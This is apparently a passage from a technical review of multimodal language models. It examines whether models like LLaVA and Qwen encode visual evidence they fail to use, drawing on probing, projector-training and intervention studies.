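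Removing the adapters after joint training, which left the trained projector with the original language model, lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on Objaverse from 69.9% to 58.4%. The adapters and the projector had therefore both learned something useful, but a language model that had never trained on 3D objects could still classify most of them from the projector's output. The encoder may have made this easier, because its training had already matched point clouds with images and text.

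Joint training, which changes the language model, lowered the score on LingoQA, the driving dataset in *MMNeuron*, from 70.4% to 58.8% in Qwen3.5-4B and from 75.0% to 68.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. Iskandar and colleagues attribute such losses to answers that no longer followed the instructions. Verma and colleagues did not test whether fully trained LLaVA kept its general abilities, so it could have lost some of them while getting better at diagnosing skin and leaf diseases.

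Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, studied an earlier step, in which developers of models like LLaVA usually train the projector on general images with captions. The developers then train the projector and the language model together on questions and instructions. Gröger and colleagues varied the caption data from none to all 558,000 image-caption pairs and kept the joint training the same. Across 16 benchmarks, a small model averaged 30.9 with no caption training, 37.1 with 10% of the pairs, 37.7 with 20% and 38.2 with all of them, so the first 10% produced 85% of the total gain.

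They conclude that this step is mainly a coarse alignment that moves image vectors into a region of the language model's input space where joint training can start. To test this, they built a projector without training it, using a method called PORTAL. It shifts, rotates and stretches the image vectors until their average, their main directions of variation and their spread along those directions resemble those of word vectors. PORTAL never uses an image paired with a text, so it cannot learn which image vector should mean "cat". After joint training, a model with Vicuna and CLIP still reached 98.8% of the standard average score. However, a random projector reached 93.5%, which suggests that most of the performance comes from joint training, whatever the starting point.

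Documents seem to need more than coarse alignment. The first 10% of the caption data raised the DocVQA score from 8.9 to 13.1, only 62% of the gain from the full set, which reached 15.7. The Vicuna model scored 20.5 on DocVQA with PORTAL and 22.0 with the standard projector. Gröger and colleagues suspect that reading depends on the exact layout of characters, which averages and spreads don't capture.

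The two studies from 2026 measured different things, so they don't necessarily disagree when one finds that the projector needs little training and the other that it can learn almost everything a new kind of input requires. Gröger and colleagues always trained the language model after the projector, so the language model could learn whatever the projector had not. Iskandar and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so the projector had to learn more than a coarse alignment to get 3D objects right. Projector-only training on flowers and cars is consistent with this. The studies would conflict only if 10% to 20% of the data also sufficed with a frozen language model, which neither tested.

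## Probing wrong answers for visual evidence the model had encoded

When a model calls a red traffic light green, its hidden states may contain no information about the red, or they may represent the red clearly while the model answers "green" anyway. Average scores before and after fine-tuning don't distinguish these two cases. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimate how often each happens. They call an error a representation failure if the visual evidence is missing, and a utilization failure if the model encoded the evidence but didn't use it successfully.

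The models tested were the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test images were 6,074 everyday photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that marks objects and lists their attributes. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of one object and listed the permitted answers, such as 11 colours. LLaVA-NeXT got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

### How the probe reads a colour

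The probe, VELens, builds on the logit lens. For a question about a yellow car, VELens ranks the whole vocabulary at each image position inside the car's outline by how well each token fits the hidden state. The score is the share of spellings of the other ten colours that rank below the best-ranked spelling of "yellow" (with or without a capital letter or a leading space). If 36 of 40 rank below it, the score is 0.9.

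Averaging over the car's positions gives one score per layer. A logistic regression predicts from these scores whether the car is yellow. Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate regression for each colour, material and shape, using the dataset's annotations as the correct answers.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. The most accurate version compares how strongly the word "car" in the question attends to image patches inside and outside the car's outline. An error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes are positive, so in these cases the language model was presumably already attending to the car.

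The combined probe scored an attribute that an object has above one that an object lacks 95% of the time in LLaVA and 91% in Qwen. An ordinary classifier trained on the full hidden states did nearly as well on attributes (93% against 97% for colours in LLaVA). But VELens receives only one number per layer, so it has much less capacity to learn the task by itself.

### The bounds, worked on 100 errors

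The probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds on the true share of utilization failures. They used two edited copies of each photograph, one with noise over the object, which should weaken the evidence, and one with blurred surroundings, which should make the object stand out.

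Let D be the share of errors in which the probes detect evidence, D₋ the share on the noisy copies and D₊ the share on the blurred copies. The true share of utilization failures, μ, then satisfies

1 − (1 − D)/(1 − D₋) ≤ μ ≤ D/D₊

In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, the probes detect evidence in 80 and none in 20. On the noisy copies, they detect none in 50. The lower bound assumes that when evidence is missing from the original, the probes detect none at least as often as on the noisy copies, which here means at least half the time. The 20 errors where the probes detect no evidence would then include at least half of all the errors with missing evidence. Evidence is therefore missing in at most 40 errors, and at least 60 are utilization failures.

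If the probes detect evidence in 90 of the copies with blurred surroundings, the upper bound assumes that they detect it at least 90% of the time when it is present. If it were present in 89 errors, they should have detected it more than 80 times, so the limit is 88.

With the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on an assumption that is hard to check, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. For example, a photograph might be so dark that the encoder registers a banana but not its colour. The hidden states might still raise "yellow" in the ranking, since bananas are usually yellow, and the probe would report colour evidence that the encoder hadn't captured. Noise over the banana would remove this clue too. The probes could then find nothing more often on noisy copies than on originals that lack the evidence, which would make the bound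 too high.

LLaVA's result could survive a lot of this. Its published figures imply that the probes came up empty on about 69% of the noisy copies, but utilization failures would remain the majority if the probes came up empty in only 31% of the errors with missing evidence. For Qwen, that minimum is 60%, compared with about 77% on the noisy copies. (The paper also gives a detection rate of 86.5% for LLaVA's errors on unedited photographs, without explaining the difference from 84.4%. Using it would raise LLaVA's bound by about three points.)

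The labels are another source of error. Veikherman and colleagues merged similar attributes to keep the list of answers short, and they put "octagonal" under "triangular". A model that answers "round" for a stop sign would therefore be marked wrong. The probe for "triangular" was trained on the same labels, so it may well respond to octagons and cause a reasonable answer to be counted as a utilization failure.

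### Whether the model could have used the evidence

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the hidden states. The language model may have no weights that could turn this information into an answer. In that case, the information would be "encoded but unused" only because the model couldn't use it.

Veikherman and colleagues partly address this by also intervening on the model. In every layer, they multiplied the attention from the question's words to the object's patches by about 7.4, then rescaled the attention so that its total stayed the same. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected evidence and 12% of those in which they hadn't. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

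The intervention changed no weights, so the corrected answers strongly suggest that the model could sometimes have used what it had encoded. However, three quarters of the supposed utilization failures stayed wrong. Some corrections must also be luck, because one error in eight was corrected without any detected visual evidence. A less crude intervention might correct more errors, but so far the share shown to have usable evidence is far smaller than 84.4%.

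*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar result for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Deeper layers often attended to the relevant regions of the image even when the answer was wrong, and highlighting those regions raised accuracy without training.

A negative result from VELens doesn't prove the evidence was missing either, because a model can use information that a probe misses. Fully trained LLaVA did this on skin diseases.

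### Encoder, projector and decoder in turn

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where in the model a correct answer gets lost. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the vision encoder, the projector and the language model (the decoder), and compared the probes' answers with the model's written answers. Their models include LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, the two in *MMNeuron*. The tasks were recognising common objects, recognising dog breeds, counting one to four objects in synthetic scenes, and saying whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

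| Task | Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Common objects | InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Dog breeds | InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| Counting | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
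| Counting | InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Position | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Position | InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| Position | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |

The projector's output clearly still contains the information needed to identify dog breeds, but the models' answers are far less accurate than the probes. A larger language model narrows the gap but does not close it. LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters named 49.4% of the breeds correctly, while the probe on its projector reached 86.9%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the gap, since only 0.17% of the samples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 concern dog breeds.

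The language model may retain the information, even though the decoder probe's results seem to suggest that it destroys it. The probe's score often matches that of the written answers to the decimal, so the probe may simply be detecting which answer the model will give. It also averages over positions, so it could miss breed information concentrated at a single position. The flower classifier detected information about the flower at a single position in LLaVA-1.5's last layer.

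Averaging probably also explains the odd results for position, because a probe that averages all the patches discards most of what distinguishes left from right. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder because its probe is right only about half the time, but the encoder's output must contain more about position than the probe recovered. LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74% of the position questions correctly with the same kind of encoder, and guessing can't account for that, since LLaVA-1.5's language model family scored about 26% without the images.

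### Encoder readouts that need no training

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) largely avoided the advantage that a probe gains from training on labelled examples. In one task, a dot marks a point in one image, such as an animal's left leg, and the model must choose the matching point from four in another image. They compared the encoder's feature vector at the dot with those at the four options and picked the most similar. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer, required training a readout.

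The table shows their results in per cent for CLIP, first alone and then connected to Vicuna.

| Task | Options | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of objects | 4 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in the same scene | 4 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching points by function | 4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Depth | 2 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
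| Art style | 2 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 3 or 4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but none of the models built on it came first. On the task involving points in the same scene, accuracy fell from 81.9% for DINOv2's readout to 17.0% for the full model. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with their language models.

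In the matching tasks, the comparison somewhat favors the readout because it receives the exact positions of the points, while the full model first has to find the labels "REF", "A", "B", "C" and "D" in the pictures. Some of the gap may come from the model failing to find the points rather than failing to compare them.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters. Training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks, and attention to the marked points increased. This is compatible with the finding that LLaVA-1.5 can learn flowers and cars through its projector alone. A LLaVA-style projector converts each position separately, so it can make a flower easier to name but can't compare two points, which only the language model's attention can bring together.

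### When the language model repairs weak features

The language model isn't always the weak part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models using 567 photographs of animals and people. They measured how high the name of a body part, such as "ear", ranked under the logit lens at the patches showing that part. Without intervention, the average score was at least 0.8 on a logarithmic scale where 1 is best. A score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place in a vocabulary of 32,000.

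Recognising a part such as an ear usually takes context, so they blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made most parts much harder to identify. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, since the encoder had already added the context. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss, especially in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

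This matters for Huo and colleagues' indirect argument for underuse. If the language model can rebuild weakened features from other patches, it could give the same answers after losing some encoder neurons even though it normally uses their output.

Takishita and colleagues measured whether a part's name can be read from the hidden states, but not whether the model answers correctly. A language model might reconstruct the ear and still leave it out of its answer, so compensation and underuse can occur in the same model.

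### Things with and without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that language models fail to use visual information they have because they turn it into words and compare the words. When comparing two pictures of a bicycle, a model can find the pedal in both because it has a name. The joint between two tubes of the frame has no common name, so the model may invent a misleading description.

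In a matching task, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step and correctly matched 65.3% of the points that had a familiar name and 47.9% of those that didn't. A readout of its hidden states scored 68.6% on the named points and 61.6% on the unnamed ones. The unnamed points were somewhat harder even for the readout, but the gap between the readout and the model's answers was also larger for them, at 13.7 percentage points compared with 3.3.

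The difference was greater for drawn shapes. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 97.3% of common shapes such as stars and circles when it reasoned step by step, but at best 29.0% of randomly generated squiggles, which is close to chance. The readout matched 74.2% of the squiggles.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught the model names for the squiggles, using pictures and tasks that didn't require matching. Accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects ("anchor"), to 70.2% with human names and to 62.8% with random strings. Some of the gain may come from practice with the shapes, but practice alone wouldn't explain why the gain depended so much on the choice of names. In Gemma-3-4B, random strings worked best, so it's unclear what makes a good name.

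After training directly on 1,000 matching examples, however, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity and most of a set of mazes, though it had never seen mazes in training. It had apparently learned to compare shapes without naming them.

### Scans and satellite images

No medical, satellite, driving or document images appear in the experiments described here from *Encoded but Unused*, Chandhok and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, Takishita and colleagues, and Shahgir and colleagues. Some of the everyday photographs show streets, but none of these studies tests driving as a domain. The skin and leaf results are closer to the question, but they can't show whether the evidence behind any single error was missing or unused.

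VELens would also need changes before it could diagnose errors in some of these domains. Veikherman and colleagues point out that if a question requires outside knowledge, a wrong answer can mean that the model lacked the visual evidence, lacked the knowledge or failed to combine them. Most medical diagnoses require such knowledge. Counting and comparing, which many remote-sensing questions require, are difficult because the probe would have to track separate objects instead of detecting one concept in one place.

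A lack of names might help explain weak results on scans, but this is only a hypothesis, since Shahgir and colleagues' evidence comes from everyday objects, drawn shapes, faces and paintings. Radiologists have names for most of what they look for, such as "ground-glass opacity" for a hazy patch in the lung. The hypothesis depends on whether the model has learned to connect the phrase with the patch, and LLaVA-1.5 does badly on classes whose names rarely occur in its training data. But rare names usually go with rare images, so the model may also struggle because the scans are unfamiliar. Teaching it made-up names for patterns in scans, and comparing the result with equal training without names, would help separate the two explanations.

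The hypothesis is less convincing for remote sensing, where many questions are about things with common names, such as buildings and roads. Even so, a model may not connect the word "building" with a roof seen from above.
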